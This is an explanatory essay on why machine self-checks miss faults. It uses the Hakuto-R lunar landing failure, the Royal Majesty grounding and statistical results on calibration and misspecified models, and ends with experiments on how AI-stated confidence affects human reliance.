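The Tokyo company ispace tried and failed to land an uncrewed spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. ispace (2023) reports that the descent began at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and went as planned for most of the way. The lander estimated its altitude by tracking its own motion and also measured it with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two values agreed until the lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater.

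The ground dropped by about 3 kilometres there, and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. The rangefinder was correct, but its reading differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its readings from then on.

At the scheduled landing time, the lander's estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. It continued at that speed until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

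*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, points out that an explicit success criterion is valid only when the machine's state estimates and physical assumptions represent the task. "Upright, slow and at zero altitude" is a good criterion for a landing, and the lander had met it according to its own estimates. A mission controller who saw only those estimates would have expected a safe touchdown.

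The lander's designers, like Hitomi's, had added the filter to make the system safer. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said they wanted to protect the control system against a sensor hardware failure. Over a flat plain, a broken rangefinder would be the most likely explanation for a sudden extra 3 kilometres in its reading.

The original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, is a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after a major design review in February 2021, and the new route crossed the crater rim. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch, after extensive testing for the earlier one. ispace's assessment was that the landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The tests had therefore confirmed that the filter worked over terrain the lander did not cross.

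The two losses differ in where the error began. Hitomi's software had a wrong estimate before it started to reject the star tracker, and the rejection prevented a correction that would have come within minutes. The lander's altitude estimate agreed with the rangefinder until the ground below dropped suddenly, a change the software had no provision for. A better estimate of sensor noise would not have helped either spacecraft, because both sensors were accurate when the software rejected them.

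### Alternatives to permanent rejection

Removing the gate would expose a machine to every faulty reading, so engineers need a way to reject isolated errors without ignoring a working sensor indefinitely. The most obvious way is to count the rejections. With a correct model, about one in 45,000 sets of 20 compass readings would contain three or more rejections. Around the hundredth reading of the drifting compass, about 96% of sets would. A filter that discards each reading separately misses this pattern, although recording it takes almost no computation or memory.

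JAXA's report on the loss of Hitomi similarly recommends that a satellite should not reject its star tracker and rely on its calculated orientation for an extended time. But a long series of rejections doesn't show whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong. A broken rangefinder could repeatedly report the same false altitude, and a lander that eventually accepted it might switch off its engine too high or brake too late.

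When the star trackers and the calculated orientation disagree, the software needs information from another source to decide between them. For Hitomi, JAXA suggests using both star trackers, pointed at different parts of the sky, so that one can supply data if the other loses its stars. If the software gave the star trackers priority over the calculated orientation, it would still have to determine which tracker was working normally. JAXA also describes a sun sensor with a wider field of view that would switch the satellite to a safe mode once the sun was more than 30 degrees from its expected direction. This mode would reset the wrong gyroscope estimate and use the reaction wheels instead of the thrusters, which would also have avoided the bad thruster settings.

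Some of these changes reduce observation time, which several of the original choices were meant to preserve. A lower gain after each turn would have prevented the false rotation estimate, but the satellite would have taken longer to settle before observing. More sensitive switches to safe mode would interrupt healthy satellites more often. ispace planned to change its software and simulate a wider range of landings, which protects future landers mainly against the terrain that engineers think to simulate.

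JAXA also recommends checking the power from the solar panels when star-tracker data are unavailable. If the panels produce little power in daylight, they are probably not facing the sun, whatever orientation the software has calculated. Hitomi's telemetry showed a drop in panel power at 05:49, more than four hours before the thrusters fired.

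## Whether a check can detect its own blind spots

A check on solar-panel power could have exposed Hitomi's wrong orientation. But a check cannot detect a fault that changes nothing it measures, however much its alarm rule is improved.

### Faults that leave the data unchanged

Suppose a delivery robot measures distance by counting the turns of its wheels. Its self-model gives the wheels a circumference of 100 centimetres, but wear has reduced it to 97. To travel 50 metres, the software orders 50 turns, the counter records 50 turns, and the robot stops 1.5 metres short. A check that compares ordered turns with counted turns detects no error, because new and worn wheels produce the same counts.

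The general argument takes only two lines. Let d be any record the check might receive, and let A(d) be the probability that the check raises an alarm for that record. Then

P(alarm | sound) = Σ P(d | sound) A(d)

P(alarm | faulty) = Σ P(d | faulty) A(d)

where each sum runs over all possible records. If every record is equally probable in both situations, the two sums are equal. A check that raises a false alarm 2% of the time then also catches the fault 2% of the time. A cleverer rule changes A(d), but A(d) appears in both sums. Longer records don't help either if they, too, have the same distribution in both situations. Such a fault is a blind spot of the check in the strictest sense.

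Many faults change the data only slightly. The total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two situations give to any set of records, so a check's alarm rates in the two situations can differ by at most δ. For slip rates of 1% and 2%, δ is 0.15 after 20 moves. A check with a false-alarm rate of 2% can therefore detect the higher slip rate at most 17% of the time, whatever rule it uses. After 1,000 moves, δ rises to about 0.8, so a longer record makes this fault easier to detect, but for the worn wheels δ stays at zero however many moves are recorded.

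An engineer can remove this blind spot by painting a mark on the floor 50 metres from the start, since only a robot with worn wheels would stop short of it. But the new check relies on the mark being in the right place. If the engineer painted it at 48.5 metres by mistake, the robot with worn wheels would stop on the mark and pass.

### Why sensitivity to one error costs sensitivity to another

A check can also be poor at detecting errors that do change its data. Suppose a robot takes 100 compass readings along a surveyed line, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 degree. One check adds up the signed differences between the readings and the true direction. Another adds up the squares of those differences. An engineer sets both to raise false alarms 5% of the time.

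| Error in the compass | Alarms from the sum | Alarms from the squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Always 0.3° to the right | 85% | 16% |
| Alternately 0.3° right and left | 5% | 16% |
| Alternately 1° right and left | 5% | Over 99.9% |

The sum is much better at finding a small steady error, but alternating errors cancel out in it, however large they are. Running both checks covers both kinds of error. But to keep false alarms at about 5% overall, the engineer has to raise each check's alarm threshold, and the sum then catches the steady error 78% of the time instead of 85%.

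Janssen proved in *Global power functions of goodness of fit tests* (2000) that, for a given amount of data, any test has good power against only a finite number of the infinitely many independent ways the data can depart from a model. Against the rest, it raises alarms hardly more often than it would for a correct model. Given enough data, some tests detect every fixed departure that changes the distribution of their data, but the amount they need depends on the departure, which the engineer doesn't know.

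Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend a set of different tests, each sensitive to different failures, but warn that more tests also produce more false positives. They count a model as correct only if it includes the right causes, whereas tests can compare only the distributions of observed data. A robot's model might list traffic as the cause of late deliveries when the real cause is a weak motor. If both explanations predict the same delivery times on the usual routes, the model will pass every test on those times but predict the wrong time on an empty road.

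### How an agent's actions can conceal its error

A robot's actions partly determine what data it receives. If its map wrongly shows a bridge as closed, the planner avoids the bridge, and the camera never records that it is open. Game theorists call a stable situation like this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player acts in the best way given certain beliefs, and the feedback from those actions never contradicts the beliefs. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. Formenti also proves that more informative feedback allows fewer of these equilibria in a version where players distrust their own models.

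The robot could discover the truth about the bridge by driving there once. But a wrong model may not include the correct answer, and *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends the idea to that case. Its players settle on the belief that fits best among those they consider possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Berk's work on wrong statistical models. Here, though, the players' actions help generate the data, so the best-fitting belief depends on what they do.

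Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, applied this to people who are certain that they are better at something than they are, and who learn about everything except their own ability. A machine with one wrong constant in its self-model and a learning algorithm for the other quantities is in the same position. One of the paper's formulas for output, with a simple cost of effort, can describe a delivery robot:

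output = (a + e)b − e²/2 + noise

Here a is the robot's ability, e is its effort (for example, how much battery power it uses), and b represents the conditions, which determine how much ability and effort achieve. The term e²/2 is the penalty for effort. The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, but an engineer has fixed a at 2, and the software estimates only b from the results.

Each extra unit of effort adds b to output and subtracts e, so the best effort is e = b. The robot starts with the correct estimate, b = 1, and predicts an average output of 2.5, but the actual average is 1.5. Since the software can't lower a, it lowers b to 0.667, the value at which a robot of ability 2 would average 1.5 with this effort. Effort now seems less worthwhile, so the robot reduces it, and output falls. The table assumes that the robot collects many results before each revision.

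| Effort | Predicted average | Actual average | New estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2.500 | 1.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.556 | 1.444 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.445 | 1.430 | 0.619 |
| 0.619 | 1.430 | 1.427 | 0.618 |
| 0.618 | 1.427 | 1.427 | 0.618 |

The process stops where prediction and result agree. This requires (2 + b)b = 1 + b, or b² + b = 1, which gives b = 0.618. The robot now predicts an average of 1.43 and achieves it, although it could have averaged 1.5. It would have done better if the software had never revised b. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating. They prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs converge in this way with probability 1. For this formula, the conditions include upper limits on effort and on b.

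A check that compares predictions with results will now pass, because the differences between late results and their predictions have exactly the distribution that the noise should have. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this holds in the limit of infinite data, and for any subset of results chosen in advance.

The error reappears when the dispatcher moves the robot to a job where everyone knows that b = 1. The software predicts an output of 2.5, but the robot delivers 1.5. The dispatcher had no reason to expect this after a long record of accurate predictions.

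An engineer could have found the error earlier by occasionally making the robot work at an effort of 1. The model predicts an average of 1.35 at that effort, but the true average is 1.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 370 trials would reveal the difference with 80% probability. Comparing the averages at the two levels of effort would also show what is wrong. The difference between them depends on b but not on a, so it gives b = 1, and either average then gives a = 1. The software would not choose these trials by itself, because it calculates that each one loses 0.07, when it actually gains 0.07.

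*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with laboratory evidence from people, but it also found that letting biased participants experiment and gather new information was ineffective and sometimes made things worse. An agent that interprets its own trials with a fixed wrong value can explain the results away. The engineer's comparison avoids this because it doesn't use that value.

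A wrong self-model can even be harmless in the original job. Suppose output is (a + b)e − e²/2, where a is ability, b is conditions and e is effort, and the true total of a and b is 2. Software that fixes a at 2 estimates b as 0, gets the total right and chooses the best effort, 2. Heidhues and colleagues prove that long-run behaviour is always optimal only if ability and conditions combine into a single quantity in this way. But if someone then sets b to 1, the software computes a total of 3, chooses an effort of 3 and predicts an output of 4.5. The robot delivers 1.5, which is less than the 2 it achieved before.

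### A forecaster that is certain of its own calibration

A machine might also use its own probabilities to calculate how likely it is to be well calibrated. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that the answer is always 1 for a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities are consistent with one another and cannot commit it to a set of bets that is certain to lose. Each day the forecaster gives a probability for an event on the next day, then learns what happened. Someone selects test days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as all days with a forecast near 30%. The forecaster is well calibrated if, over an infinite number of test days, the average forecast and the proportion of events converge.

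The proof relies on each forecast being the forecaster's own expected value. Under the forecaster's probabilities, each day's error therefore averages zero, whatever happened before, so the errors do not tend to add up in one direction and their average shrinks to zero over many days. The proof does not use what the weather actually does.

Suppose a robot's software predicts a median time for each delivery, giving a 50% chance that the robot arrives later. Of 50 deliveries, 40 arrive later than the median. By the software's own probabilities, the chance of a result at least this bad is about one in 84,000. An engineer would conclude that the software is wrong. But if the software's probabilities are coherent, each forecast already takes the earlier deliveries into account, so the software must treat the 40 late arrivals as bad luck and can't coherently correct the next forecast any further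 because of them.

Dawid was uncomfortable with this result. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he accepted a form of Cromwell's rule, which warns against giving any serious possibility a probability of zero. He proposed treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system's, and revising or replacing them when they clearly conflict with reality. He admitted that this makes the forecaster incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts afterwards. The problem is less serious for a machine than for a person, because engineers can discard software whose forecasts fail, using a standard outside the software's own probabilities.

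Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less concerned. Coherence requires only that beliefs agree with one another, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane also pointed out that the theorem is about an infinite future, and no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it also means the forecaster's certainty is useless to an operator, who has to decide after 50 deliveries.

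Dawid had wondered whether some coherent forecaster could use its own record so well that it would never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) showed that none exists. The proof uses a sequence in which an event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50%, so the forecasts can't match how often the events occur.

*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) turned this into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. Dawid had replied to earlier results of this kind that the sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated are rare, in the sense that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them total probability zero. Belot instead used topology to measure how large a set of sequences is. Suppose two players take turns adding a finite run of outcomes to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can always add a run long enough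 to leave the forecaster badly miscalibrated, on average by at least 25 percentage points on either its high-forecast or its low-forecast days. Topologists therefore call the set of sequences on which the forecaster succeeds "meagre", or negligible. A Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated, even though every forecaster fails on all but a meagre set of sequences.

Belot grants that this need not trouble a statistician who uses Bayesian methods only as a practical tool. We also have good reason to doubt that topological size is relevant. The sequences in which a coin lands heads half the time in the long run are also meagre, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1, so "typical" in Belot's sense doesn't mean likely. His argument still shows that the forecaster's certainty comes from its prior and not from any general guarantee.

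### What calibration leaves open about the next case

A forecaster can escape the hostile sequence by randomizing its forecasts. Foster and Vohra, whom Belot cites, showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated this way on any sequence, provided the outcome can't depend on the result of the random draw. One method restricts forecasts to a fixed set of values, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records whether events have been too frequent or too rare at each value. When events have been too frequent at one value and too rare at the next one up, the forecaster draws between the two, with odds that make the expected errors balance whatever happens. The calibration is approximate, but a finer set of values improves it. *Calibeating* (2020) describes procedures that need no random draws and achieve a modified standard, continuous calibration.

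These procedures use only past forecasts and outcomes, with no knowledge of weather, roads or robots, so a good calibration record does not prove that the forecaster understands what it is forecasting.

Dawid gives a simpler example of how calibration can hide a wrong model. Suppose the software models a lift as having the same chance of working every day, regardless of what happened on other days. The lift actually works 80% of the time after a day when it worked, and 20% of the time after a day when it failed. It works on half of all days, so the software learns to report about 50% and is calibrated. But a dispatcher who knows that the lift worked yesterday should expect 80% today. Checking only the days that follow a working day would reveal the error, because the forecasts for those days average 50% and the lift works on 80% of them. The check will include that selection only if someone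 thinks of it or happens to include it among many others.

Calibration thus describes averages over a chosen group of cases. It doesn't determine the probability for the next case if that case differs from the group in a relevant way. The robot that was wrong about its own ability had perfectly accurate averages in its old job, but its next report was wrong by a full unit of output.

### Agents that are smaller than their world

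Whether forecasts are actually calibrated, and not just expected to be by the forecaster, depends on which hypotheses the forecaster considers. A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among those hypotheses. Dawid shows that when the problem is realizable, a Bayesian's forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated, as long as the prior doesn't exclude any part of the model family and the data can identify the right parameters.

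An agent that is part of its world can't represent every state of that world separately. Suppose a robot's memory has n bits, and so 2ⁿ possible configurations. The world contains that memory and at least one other thing, such as a door that can be open or closed, so the world has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ configurations. The robot therefore has too few memory configurations to assign a different one to each state of the world, even if it uses all its memory for this and keeps none for its software.

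This argument is about complete states of the world, not its laws. A small agent could in principle hold the right laws, because a short program can describe a very large world, just as the rules of chess cover more games than any computer could store. But to predict a delivery from the laws of physics, the software would need the exact present state of the streets and far more computing power than a robot has. In practice it uses an approximation, so the real process is not among its hypotheses. Kadane made a similar point about people, who cannot even list all the events that could affect a future forecast.

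A different problem arises when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a dispatcher sends a helper whenever the robot reports less than a 50% chance of success. The delivery almost always succeeds with the helper and almost always fails without one. A report below 50% is then usually followed by success and any other report by failure, as in the sequence that defeats every forecaster, so no report the robot can make is accurate.

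An agent can still make a good prediction without knowing the full truth. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that engineers routinely use models they know to be false, such as Newtonian mechanics. The predictions are valid as long as the model's errors don't significantly affect the quantity being predicted, so engineers have to assess a model separately for each use.

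An agent can also be cautious about the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong. One approach that Formenti reviews is to evaluate a plan under an unfavourable probability distribution, with a penalty for moving away from the agent's own model. If p₀ is the model's distribution and u the value of the outcome, the plan is worth

min over p of { E_p[u] + λ KL(p, p₀) }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p₀, and a smaller λ means more caution. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the plan of the robot whose model gives it a 90.4% chance of completing ten moves is worth 0.90 without caution, 0.85 with λ = 1, and 0.46 with λ = 0.2. The designer has to choose λ, and the robot's records may give little help. The method also can't account for a failure that the model treats as impossible, because the penalty for giving it any probability is infinite. If the model gives the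 plan a 100% chance of success, the plan is worth exactly 1 for every λ.

### The missing test for coverage

Before relying on a report, an operator would like to know whether the model leaves out anything important. Israelsen and colleagues call this coverage, and ask to what extent the parts of a Markov decision process are necessary and sufficient to describe all relevant aspects of the task. They know of no technique that can answer this question and describe coverage indicators as an important open area.

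They place coverage under agreement with the user's intentions rather than model validity, which makes sense because relevance depends on the user's purpose. A model with no term for temperature may be complete for a dispatcher who only wants doughnuts delivered on time, but not for one who wants them warm. Comparing the model's predictions with the truck's records couldn't show whether the model needs that term.

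A coverage indicator should rise when designers add a relevant state to the model and fall when they remove one. It should also give the same value to models that describe the task equally well in different ways. This is hard because there are infinitely many equivalent descriptions. For example, one model might record a truck's position by street name and another by coordinates. An indicator that counted variables would rate the two models differently even though they are equivalent.

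Israelsen and colleagues suggest some starting points, such as having a language model interview the user about goals the designers missed, or measuring the distance between the machine's model and one that people already accept as adequate. Either method might find real omissions. But the interview depends on what the user thinks to mention, and the comparison can't find anything that the accepted model also leaves out. Better tools can therefore help check coverage, but they can't provide a complete test of it.

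*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) makes the stronger claim that whatever lies outside a model's specification does not appear at all, even as a wider error bar. The essay synthesizes earlier work, and Fauriat discloses that a language model generated its prose. The claim is right about ranges that software computes within a model, such as the compass filter's reported error. But an omitted influence can still leave evidence in the observations, as the compass drift did, so a model can contradict its own data before anyone knows what is missing. An omission stays completely hidden only if it hasn't yet affected any of the data that someone checks.

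### Checks on checks

Engineers can add a second check to test the assumptions of the first, but the second check has assumptions too. Fauriat argues that no procedure for judging whether a model is adequate can end this regress, because the procedure must itself specify what to examine and what counts as adequate.

Additional checks help, but the regress limits what they achieve. Suppose 5% of all faults leave no trace in the data that a robot's checks use, and each check independently misses 20% of the other faults. One check misses 24% of all faults, two miss 8.8%, and three miss 5.8%. Adding more brings the share closer to 5% but never below it. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 2%, ten checks would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of inspections of a sound robot. Real checks would probably miss more faults than this calculation suggests, because checks that one team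 writes for one machine tend to miss the same things.

Only new kinds of data can reduce the 5%. Evidence is usefully independent if the fault that corrupts the first measurement doesn't corrupt the second in the same way. A tape measure can expose worn wheels because its length doesn't depend on them. A second wheel counter would be separate hardware, but with equally worn wheels it would have the same error.

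Physicists deliberately arrange this kind of independence. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe how ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, study similar questions separately and keep unpublished results from each other. They also cite the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The surprise led to further checks and a wish for independent verification by another experiment, ICARUS. Physicists eventually traced the result to faulty timing equipment. Analysing the same recorded times more precisely could not have corrected the timing error.

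Even independent evidence may not show why two results disagree. Cosmologists can use radiation left over from the early universe to calculate how fast the universe is expanding, or they can measure the rate with supernovae and other distance indicators. The two values disagree, and researchers still debate whether the standard model of cosmology is incomplete or one of the measurements has an undiscovered error.

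Engineers sometimes need predictions for conditions nobody has measured. Oliver and colleagues rely on the structure of the model to justify such predictions, since agreement with past observations is not enough on its own. Many engineering models combine a very reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable parts that engineers fit to data. The predictions can go beyond past conditions if the theory still holds and each fitted part stays within its tested range.

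Suppose a robot has only operated at a total mass of 100 kilograms, on ramps of up to 6 degrees, and the dispatcher wants to send it up a 3-degree ramp at 200 kilograms. In mechanics, the force of gravity along a ramp is the weight times the sine of the slope, which is about 103 newtons both for 100 kilograms at 6 degrees and for 200 kilograms at 3 degrees. Ignoring rolling resistance, the motor would work within its tested range, so the engineers can predict its performance with the heavier load. They still have to check separately whether the wheels and frame can carry 200 kilograms. The regress ends here with a theory that still rests on assumptions, but that people trust because of extensive evidence from outside the robot.

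### Finding errors without proving that none remain

An alarm can reveal that something is wrong, but silence is evidence only against faults that would probably have triggered the alarm.

Suppose that of 100 robots, 80 have sound models, 10 have faults that a check can detect, and 10 have faults that don't change its data. The check catches 90% of the detectable faults and raises a false alarm for 1% of the robots whose data look normal. Before the check, a robot has a 20% chance of having a wrong model. If the check raises no alarm, the chance is still 12%. Collecting enough data to catch every detectable fault would reduce it only to 11%. The check can't be used to estimate how many robots have hidden faults, because those robots produce the same data as the sound ones. That estimate would have to come from another source, such as inspections of robots that later failed.

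Engineers can certify a narrower claim by testing the outcome directly. If a robot makes 3,000 independent moves without a slip, they can state with 95% confidence that its slip rate is below 0.1% under the test conditions. The bound covers every cause of slipping present during the test, including causes nobody has thought of, and it doesn't rely on the robot's self-model. It no longer applies if the tyres wear down or the dispatcher sends the robot onto ice, and the test results can't show when this has happened.

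## How a wrong report changes what the operator does

Since no set of checks finds every fault, some wrong reports will reach the operator. They do harm when they change a decision. Suppose a failed delivery costs the company 100 euros, and for 20 euros the dispatcher can send a helper who guarantees success. The helper is worth the money if the chance of failure is above 20%. The robot that slips on one move in ten reports a 90.4% chance of success, so the dispatcher expects an average loss of 9.60 euros per delivery and sends nobody. The true chance of failure is 65.1%, so the average loss is 65.10 euros, about 45 euros more than the helper would have cost. If the true chance of success had been 85%, sending nobody would have been the right decision despite the wrong report.

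The standard terms for the two kinds of bad decision, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on a machine for something it doesn't do well enough, and disuse is not relying on one that would have done the job well. A robot that reports a 35% chance of success when its true chance is 90.4% leads to disuse, because the dispatcher pays 20 euros for a helper to avoid an average loss of 9.60 euros.

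Disuse also happens without any report. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) includes interviews with operators of search-and-rescue robots. One said, "you just want to take over because you don't trust them", and another recalled an intervention that had done more harm than good.

### From the report to the harm

During a long task, the operator can still notice an error and step in. A confident report makes this less likely, partly by lowering the operator's estimate of the chance that something has gone wrong. If the dispatcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the robot is on the wrong street, and a mistake would cost 100 euros, then even a perfect check is worth only 1 euro. If checking takes more than 1 euro's worth of the dispatcher's time, the dispatcher will reasonably stop doing it.

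Signs of trouble may turn up anyway. Suppose a customer mentions a shop that the robot should not be passing, and such a remark is ten times as likely if the robot is on the wrong street. By Bayes' rule, the dispatcher's estimate of the chance that it is on the wrong street should rise from 1% to about 9%. The customer is still more likely to be mistaken, so the dispatcher can reasonably dismiss the remark. A second independent sign of the same strength should raise the estimate to 50%, and a third to 91%. But if the dispatcher dismisses each sign and judges the next one from 1% again, the estimate never gets above about 9%. A dispatcher who had started at 20% would have reached 71% after the first sign.

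Meanwhile the robot continues, and an error that grows with time or distance gets larger.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

All of these steps occurred on the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

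The antenna cable of the ship's satellite navigation (GPS) receiver ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated from the antenna enough for the receiver to lose the satellites. The receiver picked them up again briefly about a quarter of an hour later, then lost them for good. The investigators could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable, damaged it during maintenance, or neither.

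Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method doesn't account for sideways drift, and a wind from the east-north-east was pushing the ship off its route at an average of about half a mile per hour.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, showing "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, marking its data as invalid and closing a switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The receiver was also in the chart room behind the bridge console, so an officer at the console could easily miss the chirp and the letters.

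The autopilot ignored the mark on the data. Its maker, STN Atlas, had assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions and leave the position blank if it had none. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that other equipment would read the mark. The main display therefore still showed the ship on its planned route. The software on Hitomi and the Hakuto-R lander rejected a working sensor, whereas the Royal Majesty's accepted one that had failed.

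### Checks that share a source

The autopilot checked its position by continuously calculating a dead-reckoned position of its own and comparing it with the receiver's. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, it sounded a loud alarm. This check was sensible while the receiver was getting satellite signals, because the two positions then came from different sources.

Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and the same speed log. If x is the ship's true position and w is the drift that dead reckoning misses, then

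receiver's position = x − w

autopilot's position = x − w

difference = 0

The difference is zero for any value of w. In practice the two positions were "virtually identical", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter sent to shipping organisations two months after the accident. By the end, the error was more than 150 times the alarm limit in use, but none of the settings available to the crew, from 10 to 990 metres, would have helped.

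The check was also weak because the autopilot restarted its own calculation from the receiver's position whenever the two positions agreed to within the limit. It could therefore detect a sudden jump in the receiver's position, but it would probably have missed a slow drift even if it had had its own compass and speed log.

The ship also had an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. But the autopilot could accept only one receiver at a time, so it couldn't compare the two, and its display couldn't show both. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, concludes that comparing the two positions, with an alarm if they differed too much, might have prevented the accident. The alarm limit would have had to be wider than 200 metres, since officers expected the two systems to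 differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. But even with a limit of two miles, a steady drift of half a mile per hour would have set off the alarm after about four hours, whereas the ship sailed on for about 33 hours.

The officers' own checks also depended on the GPS receiver. The captain required them to mark the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They read the coordinates from the receiver, so the marks always matched the electronic map, and both were wrong. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

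### Signs that the officers explained away

The officers still had several chances in the last four hours to notice the error. They expected to enter a shipping lane marked by buoys.

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar echo appeared about where and when the chief officer expected the first buoy. | He took it for that buoy without seeing it. It was probably a different one, 17 miles west of the route. |
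| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared. | The second officer told the master he had seen it. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered. | The second officer switched to manual steering. The ship grounded five minutes later. |

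The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, and sailors can't generally see them from the shipping lane. The second officer later explained his answer about the missing buoy by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Together, the missing buoy, the lights and the discoloured water were strong evidence that the ship was off course, though a single missing echo can have an innocent explanation. He seems to have judged each sign against a map that showed the ship on course.

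The master took care to check the ship's position. He asked the chief officer about the first buoy three times and the second officer about the second buoy twice, and he went to the bridge to look at the chart and the map. But the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly by its GPS position, and the second officer had used GPS instead of sighting the second. Their reports looked like independent confirmations of the ship's position, but both depended on the GPS receiver the master was trying to check.

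Other instruments could have exposed the error, but the crew had not set them up to do so. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, so it didn't show Nantucket, which was less than 10 miles away. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. Set to the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers trusted GPS because of their experience with it. The system had worked well for more than three years, and they had learned to recognise its faults. When the satellite signal was poor, the position jumped, the map moved erratically and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. They therefore had some reason to think GPS was working when the map was steady and the alarm was silent. The NTSB compares this to a known problem in aviation, where crews come to rely on a backup warning and stop watching the primary indicator.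 Here the primary indicator was the letters on the receiver's screen. All the officers knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them, even though they read the coordinates from the same screen.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, followed by poor training and by flaws in the system's design and in the procedures for using it. Blaming the officers alone would be unfair, because the equipment did not show its failure where they worked.

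The map showed a position without a probability or a margin of error. The accident is therefore good evidence of how people rely on a machine that appears to be working, but not of how much a stated confidence of, say, 99% would have added to that reliance. An explicit margin of error might even have helped, if it had widened after the system lost the satellites and so warned the officers. But if the software had calculated the margin by assuming good satellite data, it would have stayed small and reassured them further. Experiments can separate the effect of stated confidence from that of the machine's performance, because researchers can vary one while keeping the other fixed.

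### Experiments with false or random confidence

Conlon and colleagues did this with a simulated robot in the study that translated outcome scores into words. They recruited 155 people online to get the robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could steer the robot themselves or let it drive. They lost a little of their bonus for each move they steered and much more if the robot fell into a crater. Some participants saw reports based on the robot's simulations, while others saw one of the five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence, that the software picked at random.

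Participants steered more when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence and let it drive more when the report was better. This held when the researchers analysed all the reports together, including the random ones, and they noted that participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. They don't give a separate effect size for the random reports, so the study doesn't show how strongly participants followed reports that contained no information.

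Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested confidence that was wrong by a known amount. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI system's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. The system was a set of prepared answers, 70% of which were correct for every group. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

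Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, 42 per group. In the first, they practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, the researchers told them during practice whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them which answers were right. Participants in both experiments then worked on 30 more photographs without feedback. The misuse rate measures how often people followed wrong advice, and the disuse rate measures how often they rejected correct advice.

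| Average stated confidence | Help during practice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
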